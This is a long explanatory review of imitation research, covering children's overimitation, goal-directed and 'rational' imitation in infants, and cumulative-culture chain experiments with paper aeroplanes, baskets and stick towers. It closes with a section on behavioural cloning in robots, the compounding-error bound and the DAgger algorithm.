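### Children may want to be like the demonstrator

Copying someone can show that you like them or want to belong. Nielsen and Blank (2011) showed children two adults opening the same container, one with useless steps and the other without. One adult then left, and the other handed the container to the child. Children performed the useless steps if the adult who had used them stayed, and skipped them if that adult had left. In both cases they had seen the container opened without those steps, so a false belief about how it worked cannot easily explain the difference. However, the adult's presence may have reminded the children of a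 rule rather than made them want to be liked.

*Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021) found that children copied prosocial and antisocial demonstrators equally at first. They favoured the prosocial ones only after learning that there was more than one way to do the task. If affiliation were the main reason for copying, people should copy much less from an unfriendly demonstrator or from a stranger who isn't paying attention to them.

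Whiten and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, put a transparent puzzle box on public display at Edinburgh Zoo and had someone posing as a visitor open it as other visitors approached. This person used both necessary and useless actions but did not address the observers, who didn't know they were in an experiment. Most of the children and most of the adults copied every useless action. A wish to please a particular person can hardly explain this, though visitors might still have thought the exhibit had to be used in a certain way.

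### Children may copy first and refine later

Horner, Whiten and others have also proposed that children follow a sensible default of copying everything at first and dropping the unnecessary steps as they gain experience. This default makes sense even if a child doesn't believe that each step is necessary, because most things adults do on purpose have some use and working out the exceptions takes effort.

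The invented calculation can also show when refining saves time. Suppose again that p is 50%, and that the learner will use the box N times. Always copying the step adds 5N seconds. If the learner instead leaves the step out the first time, and copies it afterwards only if that first attempt fails, the average added time is 0.5 × (60 + 5(N − 1)) seconds. The two policies take equal time when N is 11, and for fewer uses always copying is faster on average. Each child in Horner and Whiten's experiment had only six attempts, three with each box. With a clear box, though, a learner could often see whether the step mattered, so the default explains the children's behaviour only if they did not use what they could see.

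If children follow such a default, experience with the task should make them copy less, and in several experiments it did. In one described by Hoehl and colleagues, five-year-olds who had explored a reward container on their own were less likely to adopt useless steps than those who had first watched a puppet open it. In another, five-year-olds learned the efficient method from one adult and then watched a second adult add useless steps. They performed those steps no more than children who had seen no demonstration.

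If children keep copying a step after they have learned that it is unnecessary, that is evidence against this explanation. Speidel et al. (2020) found this in preschool children, who watched a video of an efficient two-step method and used it themselves, but still copied the useless actions when they then watched a four-step version. Earlier success with a short method seems to have stopped the five-year-olds from doing this. The two experiments used children of different ages and different demonstrations, so the results need not conflict, but copying in order to learn does not fully explain why a child would replace a method that works with a longer one.

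A 2014 experiment led by Stefanie Hoehl suggests that how children learn of a better method also affects whether they adopt it. Five-year-olds who had copied useless steps dropped them after an adult spoke to them, made eye contact and demonstrated the efficient method. When a stranger demonstrated the same method but ignored them, they kept the useless steps, even though they were alone when they opened the box. At the start of the experiment, however, they had copied useless steps equally whether the adult engaged with them or ignored them.

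No single explanation fits all these results. Hoehl and colleagues think that children have both learning goals and social goals, and that the situation determines which matter more. This fits the evidence better than any one motive does, but it is harder to test because almost any pattern of copying could come from some mixture of the two. To be testable, it needs to predict which situations will make children copy less. Showing children the efficient method first should reduce copying by focusing them on the reward, so Speidel et al.'s result is hard to explain on this view too.

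### Bonobos, adults and different cultures

Clay and Tennie designed a test in which copying an action would not move any part of the object. A demonstrator held a small wooden box with a reward inside and made two gestures before opening it. In one version, she rubbed the top with the back of her hand and then rotated her wrist in the air. In another, she traced a cross on the top with a finger and then traced the groove around the box. After three demonstrations, she gave each participant a replica that couldn't be opened.

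Of the 53 children aged three to five who saw the gestures, 42 copied at least one before trying to open the box, and 15 copied both. None of the 19 children who saw no gestures made any. None of the 46 bonobos, at a sanctuary in the Democratic Republic of Congo, copied a gesture. They bit, kicked, shook and pounded the box instead.

This is strong evidence that the two groups behave differently, but it doesn't show that the bonobos noticed the gestures were useless and chose to skip them. The bonobos may have been unable to copy them, or uninterested. Even the human-reared apes in Subiaul's review were poor at copying gestures. Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees could reproduce a visible state of the box, with the rod in the top hole, whereas the bonobos would have had to match actions that didn't visibly change the box. As in the rake experiment, the demonstrator was human. She also stayed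 in the room, which may have encouraged the children to copy.

Children do not seem to grow out of overimitation. McGuigan, Makinson and Whiten (2011) reported that adults copied useless tool actions more faithfully than young children did. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* (2025), drawing on earlier research, also describes overimitation as emerging between 18 months and three years and increasing into adulthood. A young child's poor understanding of machines is therefore unlikely to be the only cause, since overimitation should then decline with age. The increase is easier to explain if people become more aware of conventions as they grow up, or if copying others has usually served them well.

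Researchers have also found overimitation outside Western countries, including among Bushman children in the Kalahari. However, Berl and Hewlett (2015) reported cultural differences in how much the Aka and the Ngandu, two peoples of the Congo Basin, overimitate. This suggests that upbringing affects how closely people copy, even if the tendency is widespread. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* (2017) reported that boys copied useless actions more than girls did across cultures, a difference that none of the explanations above predicts.

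## Children who reach for the right ear with the wrong hand

The children at the puzzle box copied more than the result required, but in a simpler game, young children copy less than an adult asks for. The adult sits opposite the child and touches one of her own ears, and the child has to mirror her. If the adult reaches across her face to touch her left ear with her right hand, the child should touch their right ear with their left hand. From the age of three, children usually choose the correct ear, but they often use the right hand, which doesn't have to cross the body.

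The neurologist Henry Head wrote about this test in 1920 in his work on aphasia, and psychologists soon found that healthy children make the same mistake. One early explanation was that children's nerve connections across the body's midline are immature. In *General Processes, Rather Than "Goals," Explain Imitation Errors*, Bird, Brindley and colleagues (2007) point to later evidence against this explanation. Adults who have to respond quickly also replace crossed movements with uncrossed ones more often than the reverse.

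### Taking away the object

Bekkering, Wohlschläger and Gattis (2000), in *Imitation of gestures in children is goal-directed*, proposed that children treat the ear as the goal and the hand as a way of reaching it. They tested children aged three to six, with an average age of just over four. In one experiment, the adult touched the same ear every time, sometimes with the nearer hand and sometimes with the other, and the children used the wrong hand less often.

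Using only one ear also makes the game easier, because the child has to tell apart two gestures instead of four. Another experiment kept the number of gestures the same. The adult touched a place on the left or right side of a table with her left or right hand. Coloured dots marked the places in one condition but not in the other. With the dots, the children tended to reach for the correct place with the nearer hand. Without them, this error no longer predominated, though the adult made the same movements. Wohlschläger and Bekkering later found that adults copying finger movements also made more of these errors when the movements ended at dots.

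Carpenter, Call and Tomasello (2005), in *Twelve- and 18-month-olds copy actions in terms of goals*, found something similar in infants. An adult made a toy mouse hop across a mat, with sound effects. In one condition, the mouse ended up in a toy house, and the infants usually just put it in the house, without the hopping or the sounds. In the other, there was no house, and the infants copied both the hopping and the sounds. The infants may have put the mouse in the house because the house itself attracted them, but that would not explain why they copied the hopping when there was no house.

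### How a goal could select the hand

Wohlschläger, Gattis and Bekkering (2003) set out a theory of goal-directed imitation to explain these results. Applied to the ear test, it works as follows:

1. The child splits the gesture into aspects, such as the ear, the hand and the path the hand takes.
2. The child ranks these aspects as goals. Ends, such as touching an object, rank above means, such as the choice of hand.
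3. The child's limited working memory keeps only a few of the goals, and those at the top of the ranking have priority.
4. Each remaining goal triggers the movement that the child most strongly associates with it. For touching the right ear, this is a movement of the right hand.

The theory applies equally to children, adults and animals, and attributes differences in their accuracy to working memory.

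Falling back on the nearer hand also explains why children's hand errors fall mainly on crossed trials. Suppose, for illustration, that a child remembers which hand the adult used on 60% of trials. If the child picked a hand at random on the rest, hand errors would occur on 20% of both crossed and uncrossed trials. If the child used the nearer hand on those trials, errors would occur on 40% of crossed trials and never on uncrossed ones. A correct uncrossed gesture is therefore poor evidence that the child was copying the adult's choice of hand.

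The dots and the mouse fit the theory because the ranking covers only the aspects that are present. If there is no dot or house to reach, the movement ranks first and becomes the goal. In Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's formula, the theory is about the dissimilarity measure d, not the number of subgoals k. The children compare end states if there is a distinctive one, and actions otherwise. *The role of context in "overimitation"* cites related evidence from Wakefield and colleagues (2018), who asked children aged four to nine what a person was doing. The children were more likely to say that the movement itself was the goal if the person wasn't handling any objects.

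Two further experiments suggest that children see which hand the adult uses but fail to copy it. Gattis, Bekkering and Wohlschläger (2002) had the adult wear one black and one white glove, which should have made the hands easy to tell apart, but the children still made the same errors. In the other experiment, children looked at photographs of the gestures and picked out matching ones instead of imitating, and they did not make an unusual number of errors with crossed gestures.

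### Coloured cups and coloured hands

Bird and colleagues think people copy whatever is easiest to notice, tell apart and remember, as they would in any other task, and doubt that imitators rank goals at all. In the ear test, the ears stay still while the hands move from side to side, so the hand may be harder to keep track of. This could also explain the results with photographs, since a photographed hand doesn't move.

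To test their view, they used a task that psychologists had designed for adults to support the goal-directed theory. A participant watches someone pick up a pen with the left or right hand, with the thumb pointing up or down, and put it into one of two cups. The participant copies all this at the same time. In earlier experiments, adults had made the fewest errors with the cup, more with the hand and the most with the grip, as the theory predicts. But in those experiments only the cups had differed in colour.

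Bird and colleagues gave 16 students the usual coloured cups and another 16 plain cups, with a red glove on one hand and a blue glove on the other. The students with coloured cups made the usual pattern of errors. Those with coloured gloves made fewer errors with the hand than any other kind. In another experiment, 32 new students described the actions aloud instead of copying them, and the coloured cups and gloves had the same effects as before.

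The researchers then replaced the thumb-up and thumb-down grips with two that were easier to tell apart. The person in the video held the pen either between the index and middle fingers or between the ring and little fingers. When each pair of fingers had its own colour, people imitated and described the grip more accurately than any other part of the task, whereas before it had been the least accurate part.

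In the experiment with the gloves, these students made only about six errors each in 80 trials, or one in every 40 choices of cup, hand or grip. But the effect of colour was large, and it appeared again when the researchers simply told participants to copy the actions. This is good evidence against a fixed ranking with objects at the top.

The goal-directed theory can still account for the result if the ranking is flexible, so that colouring the hands makes the hand the main goal. Bird and colleagues reply that the theory would then be impossible to test. If someone's ranking can be discovered only from their errors, any pattern of errors will fit some ranking. To avoid this, researchers would have to predict the ranking from something other than the errors, as they did in the dot experiment when they removed the object and predicted what would happen.

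"Goal" may also mean what the demonstrator intends rather than the visible end state. Someone who sees a red glove might infer that the demonstrator wants to show which hand to use. Leighton, Bird and Heyes (2010), in *‘Goals’ are not an integral component of imitation*, tested this by replacing the person with moving shapes, using squares for the hands, small rectangles for the grips and ellipses for the cups. Participants responded with a real pen and cups. They were again most accurate with whichever part was coloured, although a square is unlikely to suggest an intention. So the pattern doesn't require people to infer intentions, but they might still do so when they watch a person.

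Leighton and colleagues make a similar objection to the experiment in which infants pulled apart a toy dumbbell after watching an adult fail to do so. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002) repeated the experiment with two extra conditions. In one, a screen hid the adult's action, so infants saw the toys only before and after it. In the other, the adult only moved the two parts of each toy close together. Both groups performed the intended action as often as infants who had watched a failed attempt. The infants may therefore have learned how the parts fit together, without working out what the adult was trying to do. In Meltzoff's original study, however, infants pulled the dumbbell apart less often when mechanical pincers made the failed attempt, which suggests that it mattered to them whether a person was trying.

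The black and white gloves are harder to explain with the general account, because they should have helped the children in the ear test as coloured gloves helped the students. Bird and colleagues suggest that children may pay more attention to objects than adults do, or that ears are especially noticeable because they are body parts. Either could be true, but they tested neither. Their account must also explain why removing the dots reduced errors with the hand, even though the hand was no easier to see on a bare table. The dots may have drawn attention away from the hands, which would be a general effect of attention but is hard to distinguish from giving the object priority.

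### Turning on a lamp with the forehead

According to Paulus (2012), psychologists studying infant imitation mainly asked for almost a century whether the ability is inborn or learned. A 2002 experiment prompted many of them to ask how infants select what to copy. It used a task that Andrew Meltzoff had introduced in 1988, in which an adult switches on a lamp by pressing it with his forehead. In Meltzoff's study, 8 of the 12 infants who saw this at 14 months used their own foreheads a week later, while none of the infants who had not seen it did.

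Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002), in *Rational imitation in preverbal infants*, asked why infants would copy this awkward method when they could use a hand. They showed the method to 27 infants of the same age. In one condition, the adult's hands lay free on the table, and in the other, she pretended to be cold and used both hands to hold a blanket around herself. A week later, 69% of the infants in the hands-free condition used their foreheads, compared with 21% of those who had seen her hands occupied. All the infants also used their hands.

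The researchers concluded that infants consider why the adult chose her method. If her hands were free and she still used her head, using the head must have some advantage, so it is worth trying. If she was holding a blanket, she used her head because she had to, and an infant with free hands doesn't need to. On this view, infants copy the method only if the adult seems to have chosen it freely.

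The goal-directed theory alone does not predict this difference. Lighting the lamp is the goal in both conditions, so the head touch should rank below it in both. Gergely and colleagues add that the situation can make the means worth copying too.

Other experiments gave similar results. In *Rational imitation in 12-month-old infants* (2006), infants watched an adult move a toy animal to its destination. They copied her action more when she had chosen it freely than when a barrier ruled out a more direct one. Zmyj and colleagues (2009) found the effect with the lamp at 12 months but not at nine, and only if the adult's hands were tied to the table. Researchers have also reported the effect in human-raised chimpanzees and in dogs, though Kaminski and colleagues have since offered a simpler explanation for the dogs' behavior.

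### Posture and distraction

An infant who bends down to touch a lamp with its forehead usually puts its hands on the table for balance. Markus Paulus, Sabine Hunnius and colleagues (2011) noticed that the adult had her hands on the table only in the hands-free condition. They proposed that infants copy an action more readily if it closely matches a movement they can make. Watching such an action activates their own way of performing it, a process called motor resonance.

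They tested this by separating the position of the adult's hands from whether she could use them.

| Condition | Could she use her hands? | Were they on the table? | Copying of the head touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands free | Yes | Yes | High |
| Holding a blanket | No | No | Low |
| Holding a ball in each hand | No | Yes | High |
| Hands in the air | Yes | No | Low |
| Blanket fastened with a button | Yes, under the blanket | No | Low |

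Infants copied her more often when her hands were on the table, whether or not she was free to use them. In a later experiment, Paulus and colleagues mounted the lamp so that infants could lean forward without supporting themselves. The difference between the conditions disappeared, as their account predicts.

Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) defend the rational explanation in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*. They argue that infants may not know what a button does, so an adult with a buttoned blanket and hidden hands may have looked to them like one holding the blanket. In a variation with the same blanket, the adult first failed to light the lamp with her hand and then succeeded with her head. The infants still seldom copied the head touch, although it was the only method that had worked. But the lamp was switched off when they received it, so those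 who tried a hand first may have concluded that the lamp was broken.

These objections do not apply to the balls. Defenders of the rational explanation could say that using her head was still a free choice because an adult can put down a ball whenever she likes, but she could also have let go of the blanket.

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected the blanket simply distracted the infants. They tested 58 infants in four conditions. In the two original conditions, 10 of 14 infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free, and 4 of 14 did when she was holding the blanket. In a third condition, she wrapped herself in the blanket at the start of a five-minute warm-up and played ball without using her hands, so the infants got used to how she looked. Of these infants, 11 of 15 copied the head touch even though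 her hands were occupied.

The rational explanation predicts little copying in this condition, since the infants had plenty of time to see that she couldn't use her hands. Motor resonance doesn't predict the result either, because her hands were not on the table. But the infants had just watched her kick a ball, so they may have thought that not using hands was part of the game.

In the fourth condition, the adult's hands were free but two red smileys stood on the table as distractions. Eight of 15 infants copied the head touch, fewer than in the original hands-free condition, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that distraction reduces copying is therefore weaker than the evidence that familiarity restores it.

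### Repeating the head-touch experiment

Király and colleagues (2013) also found that infants copied more when the adult's hands were free, but the difference was much weaker when she did not look at or speak to the infant. They now proposed that infants learn from adults who show that they are teaching, and do not rely only on judging whether an action is efficient.

Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, did not find the difference. They tested 30 infants in a laboratory and 33 at home or in day care, with delays of about half an hour and ten minutes.

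| Experiment | Copied when hands were free | Copied when hands were occupied or covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gergely and colleagues | 69% | 21% |
| Beisert and colleagues | 71% | 29% |
| Király and colleagues | 65% | 24% |
| Heimann and colleagues | 46% | 46% |

The last row combines both groups. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between its two rates extends about 25 percentage points in either direction, so the data are consistent with a modest effect, but not with one as large as the 48 points in the original experiment.

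One possible reason is that the infants in the 2017 study did not realize that the adult couldn't use her hands, because she wrapped herself in a blanket without shivering or saying she was cold. If they thought she could use them, the rational explanation predicts frequent copying in both conditions, but 46% is well below the 69% that Gergely and colleagues found. Zmyj and colleagues did not need a spoken explanation, although tied hands are a more obvious constraint than covered ones.

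The result is also hard to reconcile with the rival explanations. The blanket was meant to distract the infants, and the adult's hands were not on the table in front of her, but covering her hands made no difference. Heimann and colleagues describe an attempt to combine the rational and motor accounts, which found some support for both and concluded that a full theory would also need to include social cues.

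Several research groups have reproduced the original difference, but it depends on details of the demonstration that should not matter if infants are only judging whether the adult had a choice. There is good evidence that infants copy selectively, but much weaker evidence that they do so by reasoning about the adult's options. Researchers also still use the goal-directed theory. Ottoboni (2023), in *Paradoxical decrease of imitation performance with age in children*, describes imitators as taking an action apart and rebuilding it around its goals.

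### Seeing the aim and missing the movement

Researchers in these disputes mostly assume that an observer sees movements and may then infer a goal from them. In *The direct perception hypothesis*, Froese and Leavens argue instead that we usually see directly what someone is trying to do, and that this makes the physical details harder to notice. They compare it to a picture in which we can focus on either the figure or the background, but not both at once. Similarly, when we listen to a familiar language, we hear what the speaker means and pay little attention to the sounds, which stand out much more in a foreign language.

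On this view, understanding an intention can make copying less precise. An infant who sees the mouse go into the house understands the action and overlooks the hopping. Without the house, the hopping has no obvious purpose, so the infant notices and copies it. Likewise, the head touch makes sense if the adult's hands are full but is puzzling if they are free. The infant need not reason about the adult's options. Froese and Leavens also use this idea to explain overimitation, because useless steps look deliberate but have no visible purpose.

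They predict that people copy less precisely as they become familiar with a culture and understand more of what others do. The evidence is mixed. Ottoboni reports that imitation performance declines with age in children, but overimitation seems to increase into adulthood. The result with the familiar blanket is also hard to reconcile with the prediction. The infants had five minutes with an adult who couldn't use her hands, which gave them a good opportunity to understand why she used her head, yet they copied her as often as infants who had seen her hands free.

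## Paper aeroplanes: whether seeing the product is enough

Most of the experiments with apes and children involve one imitator learning from one demonstrator, but human techniques pass through many learners in turn, sometimes improving along the way. If each learner lost a tenth of what made a technique work, only about 35% would be left after ten learners, so improvement seems to require very faithful copying. Several theorists have concluded that learners must copy actions, because copying results alone would lose too much.

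*Studying Cumulative Cultural Evolution in the Laboratory* (Caldwell and Millen, 2008) attributes the claim that cultural improvement depends on faithful copying to Michael Tomasello and to Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. Tomasello compares cultural improvement to a ratchet, because faithful copying preserves a better method until someone improves it again. He thinks this depends on imitation, teaching and understanding what other people are trying to do. Boyd and Richerson (1996) argue that if learners rely on stimulus enhancement, each generation has to start from scratch.

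Boyd and Richerson's argument is incomplete, because a learner who can examine a finished tool doesn't start from scratch, even if its maker is gone. Other researchers doubt that copying an action is enough to preserve it. Cecilia Heyes cites an experiment in which budgerigars watched another bird get food with its beak or its foot. They used the method they had seen for only two trials, then relied on trial and error. Kevin Laland thinks the ability to judge which of several methods works best is more important than imitation.

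### Ten people and ten sheets of paper

Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen tested the claim with paper aeroplanes. In *Social Learning Mechanisms and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2009), they divided 700 people into 70 chains of ten, with new members joining one after another as earlier members left. Depending on the condition, newcomers could watch others fold planes, examine finished planes, receive teaching, or some combination of these.

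*Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory* (Caldwell and Millen, 2010) describes the condition that combined actions with finished planes. Each person watched for five minutes, then had five minutes to fold one sheet of A4 paper into a plane that would fly as far as possible. They threw it three times, and the researchers counted the longest flight. The plane then went on display for five minutes with its distances written beside it. Participants earned ten pence for each metre.

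Later planes flew further than earlier ones. Each person made only one plane and had no more time than anyone else, so individual practice can't explain this. The planes also improved when participants saw only finished planes, saw only others at work, or received only teaching, so seeing someone's actions was not necessary for improvement. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether actions are enough on their own, because anyone who watches a plane being folded also sees its final shape.

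Most people have folded paper planes before, so participants who saw a finished plane may have just recalled a design they already knew. Improvement along a chain also doesn't show that the last plane was better than what one person could have made after ten attempts. The claim is strongest for techniques that nobody could work out alone.

### Reeds, clay and rice

Helen Wasielewski's 2014 experiment had a different result with a less familiar task, building a device out of reeds and clay to support a weight. According to Zwirner and Thornton's *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* (2015), the devices improved along the chains if participants could watch others building, but not if they saw only finished devices.

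The two experiments differed in familiarity and in whether people could tell how well earlier products had worked. Those who saw finished aeroplanes also saw how far each had flown, whereas Wasielewski's participants had no such information about earlier devices. Zwirner and Thornton point out that people examining a tool in ordinary life often have some evidence of its performance. The lack of such evidence can't explain the difference between Wasielewski's two groups, since neither had it. But it may explain why finished planes were more useful than finished devices, because it's hard to learn from a product without knowing whether it is a good one.

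Chain experiments are also noisy, so the absence of a trend is weak evidence. When newcomers watched three people fold aeroplanes instead of one or two, Caldwell and Millen found no significant improvement over the generations. They suspect that people came and went too quickly for anyone to study a design properly. But the amount of improvement did not differ significantly between the three versions of the experiment.

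Zwirner and Thornton chose an unfamiliar task but told people how earlier products had performed. Participants had five minutes and 13 everyday materials to make a basket that would carry as much dry rice as possible for five metres. Each of three conditions had ten chains of six people, and another ten people each made six baskets alone. The last column of the table leaves out the first basket from each chain or person.

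| What the builder could use | Last basket carried more than the first | Baskets that broke |
|---|---|---|
| Finished baskets and their results | 8 of 10 chains | 14 of 50 |
| Watching others build | 8 of 10 chains | 10 of 50 |
| Spoken teaching | 7 of 10 chains | 1 of 50 |
| Their own earlier baskets | 10 of 10 people | 15 of 50 |

The improvement in the amount of rice the baskets carried did not differ significantly between the four conditions. People who saw only finished baskets copied less faithfully, changing the materials most from one basket to the next, but their baskets still improved. Builders who knew how the previous basket had performed also made more changes after a bad one, and loose copying does less harm if learners can tell what is worth keeping.

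But people working alone improved as much as the chains did. One person with half an hour of building time could therefore make baskets as good as the chains' baskets, so this experiment doesn't test the strong version of the claim either. Teaching did have a clear advantage, because the baskets made by people who had been taught hardly ever broke.

Chains can also lose actions that learners are able to copy. Caldwell and Millen describe an experiment by Emma Flynn (2008), who used Horner and Whiten's puzzle box with eight chains of five or six young children, each demonstrating for the next. The useless steps soon disappeared, and most chains ended with the most efficient method. Children may copy other children less readily than they copy adults, which could have sped up the loss of these steps.

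### A tower that children didn't invent

To test the strong version of the claim, researchers need a product that learners don't make on their own. In *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information*, Reindl, Apperly and colleagues (2017) chose a tower of sticks and plasticine. It was 46 cm tall and had three legs joined at the top, with two more sticks one above the other. In a pilot study, none of the 17 children asked to build something as tall as possible made a tower like this.

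In the main experiment, 73 children aged four and five had six minutes to build. Some saw no tower, some watched the experimenter build one, and the rest saw only a finished tower. The tower stayed in view while the children in the last two groups worked.

| What the child saw | Children | Average height | Made the three-legged tower at full size or larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tower | 23 | 17.8 cm | 0 |
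| A tower being built | 23 | 28.1 cm | 3 |
| A finished tower | 27 | 28.6 cm | 2 |

A few more children in the last two groups built smaller three-legged towers. One boy called the demonstrator's tower good but then said he would make something else. Reindl and colleagues had asked the children only to build high, so these numbers don't show how many could have copied the design if asked.

Only three children in one group and two in the other copied the design, too few for a useful comparison. The tower heights are better evidence that seeing the finished tower was enough. The difference in height between the two groups was close to zero after adjustment for age and sex, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 cm in either direction. Watching the construction may therefore have helped a little, but probably not as much as seeing a tower at all, which added more than 10 cm.

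This was one step of transmission, and a chain also needs people who improve what they receive. *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* (2018) reports that young children did not build on one another's work in an open-ended construction task. Reindl and colleagues had expected this difficulty because young children are poor at inventing tools.

### What a finished product reveals

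Reindl and colleagues suggest that seeing a finished product is enough when learners can work out how to make it. This seems true of aeroplanes, baskets and stick towers, but less so of reed-and-clay devices or stone tools. Products such as a folded sheet, a knot and a fired pot can differ greatly in how easily learners can work out how they were made.

A learner can work out from a sheet's creases where the folds go and which came first, without having seen anyone make them. If someone folds a sheet in half from left to right, then in half again from top to bottom, and opens it out, the first crease bends the same way along its whole length, while the second changes direction where it crosses the first.

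A loose knot shows the path of the cord, but different movements, such as threading an end through or pulling a loop, can produce the same path. Tightening the knot hides some of the crossings. *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution* (2023) describes an experiment by Caldwell and others in which people could learn simple knots from the finished knot or from seeing how to tie it, but complex knots required direct teaching.

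A learner can tell little from the shape of a fired pot about how long the clay dried or how quickly the kiln heated up, and nobody can turn the pot back into wet clay to find out. A learner who copied the shape perfectly but didn't fire the clay would have a pot that softens in water. But a record of the kiln's temperature might be more useful to this learner than a film of the potter's hands.

The pot shows a problem with the usual comparison between seeing a product and watching someone make it, which is that people who watch see the intermediate states as well as the actions. Wasielewski's result suggests that her participants needed more than the final state, but they may have needed to see the device take shape rather than the builder's movements. A chain in which people saw photographs of half-built devices, without the builder, would help to separate these two explanations.

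How much a product reveals also depends on who examines it. An experienced potter can learn more from a pot than a beginner can. If researchers wait until people have copied a product before deciding that it was transparent, no result can count against the explanation. They could avoid this by first asking a separate group how they think the product was made, then using the accuracy of the answers to predict which chains will improve.

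In some difficult tasks, watching isn't enough either. Zwirner and Thornton describe chains of learners that began with an expert in making stone tools by striking flakes from flint. Spoken teaching improved beginners' performance, but watching others or examining finished tools did not. Even with teaching, skill declined along the chains, though more slowly. These results are evidence that seeing the finished product can be insufficient, but they don't support the idea that copying actions provides what is missing.

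### Actions and results as backup copies

Learners who see both actions and results can use one to correct mistakes about the other. Acerbi and Tennie (2016), in *The Role of Redundant Information in Cultural Transmission and Cultural Stabilization*, built a simulation to find out how much this helps. Their example is tying a Windsor knot. The first step could be described as an action, "lift the tie over your head and let go", or as a result, "the tie moves over the head and comes to rest on the neck". Either description is enough for a learner to know what to do.

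In the simulation, a technique has n steps, and a learner succeeds only by getting all of them right. The learner has r sources of information about each step, and each source is correct with probability a. One correct source is enough for the step. If errors are independent, the probability of learning the whole technique is:

> (1 − (1 − a)ʳ)ⁿ

The part (1 − a)ʳ is the chance that every source is wrong about a step. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of getting that step right, and the power n requires this to happen at every step. With a = 50%, the formula gives the following chances of success:

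| Steps | One source | Two sources | Four sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 56% | 88% |
| 4 | 6% | 32% | 77% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 10% | 60% |
| 16 | 0.002% | 1% | 36% |

Four separate demonstrations with one source each would work as well as extra sources if the learner remembered everything from one demonstration to the next. If the learner forgot everything between them, the chance of learning four steps would be 23% instead of 77%.

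The simulation assumes that a learner can always tell which source is right. If the learner had to guess whenever two sources disagreed, the chance of getting a step right would be a² + a(1 − a), which equals a, so the second source would add nothing. A learner tying a real knot might notice that one version falls apart, but there isn't always such a clue. The errors may not be independent either, since someone standing in the way can hide both the hands and the tie.

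Acerbi and Tennie also simulated a population of 100 individuals in which the number of sources of information each one used could evolve, with a penalty for using more. Populations ended up with either simple techniques and few sources or complex techniques and many. From this, they predict that cultures with only a little accumulation should not exist.

They think their account fits the chain experiments, because aeroplanes are simple enough to need only one source of information, while reed-and-clay devices need at least two. But "results" in their simulation means the movement of the object at every step, not just the finished product. An observer who saw only that movement would do as well as one who saw only the actions. The simulation supports the use of several sources, but it doesn't show that an observer needs to see the actions.

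### Tasks that would test the claim better

Researchers still disagree about what keeps traditions going. *Replication and emergence in cultural transmission* argues that beginners preserve traditions by copying actions faithfully, largely regardless of what the actions are for. Cognition and Culture's *Relevance-based emulation as a tool for knowledge transmission and technical innovation* instead treats emulation as the main mechanism and says variation in how people reproduce a technique helps improve it.

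*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (2024) concludes from experiments with chains that accumulation is more likely when people can use teaching or language. It also cites experiments in which people improved a technique by copying successful solutions, without understanding why the technique worked. These results are a problem for any account that always requires learners to work out how a product functions, though learners must still be able to reproduce it.

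The aeroplane, basket and tower experiments did not test materials that change permanently, such as fired clay, or techniques that take more than a few minutes to learn. A pottery experiment could show one set of chains only the finished pots, another a record of the clay and the kiln at each stage, and a third a full view of the potter. Participants in all three sets would need to know which pots held water. Comparing the chains with people who each worked alone for as long as a whole chain would show whether the chains had produced anything that one person could not.

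## Robots that choose which demonstrated states to reach

Someone who copies a paper aeroplane already knows how to move their fingers, but a robot needs a motor command for every movement. Behavioural cloning is the most direct way to supply these commands. A person might steer a robot arm through a task by remote control while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's commands at each moment. Supervised learning then trains a policy, a rule that selects an action for each situation, to match the recorded actions as closely as possible.

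In Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's formula, this is the finest possible setting for actions. The demonstration is cut at every time step, so k may be in the hundreds, and d compares the two actions at each step. But training compares actions only in situations the demonstrator encountered. When the robot works alone, its own actions determine which situations it encounters next.

### How small errors add up

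Suppose a car learns from recordings of a driver who always stays in the middle of the lane. The recordings contain no examples of steering back from the edge. If the car drifts there, its policy must extrapolate, and an error may take the car even further from the recorded situations.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the worst-case cost of such errors grows with the square of the length of the task. Let T be the number of steps, and let e be the probability that the policy chooses a wrong action at any one step, as measured in the demonstrator's situations. In outline, the argument goes as follows:

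1. Until its first mistake, the policy is in the same situations as the demonstrator. The chance that its first mistake comes at any particular step is therefore at most e.
2. After that mistake it may be in unfamiliar situations, and in the worst case all its remaining actions are wrong. One slip can therefore lead to as many as T mistakes.
3. The first mistake could come at any of T steps, so the expected number of mistakes is at most T × e × T, or eT².

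If e = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100 mistakes. No imitator can make more than 100 mistakes in 100 steps, so the bound is uninformative, as it is whenever eT is at least 1. The table compares the bound with two simple cases when e = 0.01. In one, a mistake has no effect on later steps, and in the other, every action after the first mistake is wrong.

| Steps | Mistakes have no later effect | Policy never recovers | Bound (eT²) |
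|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 11 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 200 | 2 | 114 | 400 |

Compounding can turn one expected mistake into 37, even where the bound is useless. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) cite an example by Kääriäinen with two possible outputs, in which one mistake puts the learner out of step and the next puts it back. The expected number of mistakes is T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4e) + 1/2, which is about 29 for the same e and T = 100.

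Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The policy attempts the task, and the demonstrator specifies the right action for each situation the policy gets into. The computer adds these examples, including ones from the edge of the lane, to the training data, then trains a new policy on all of it and repeats the process.

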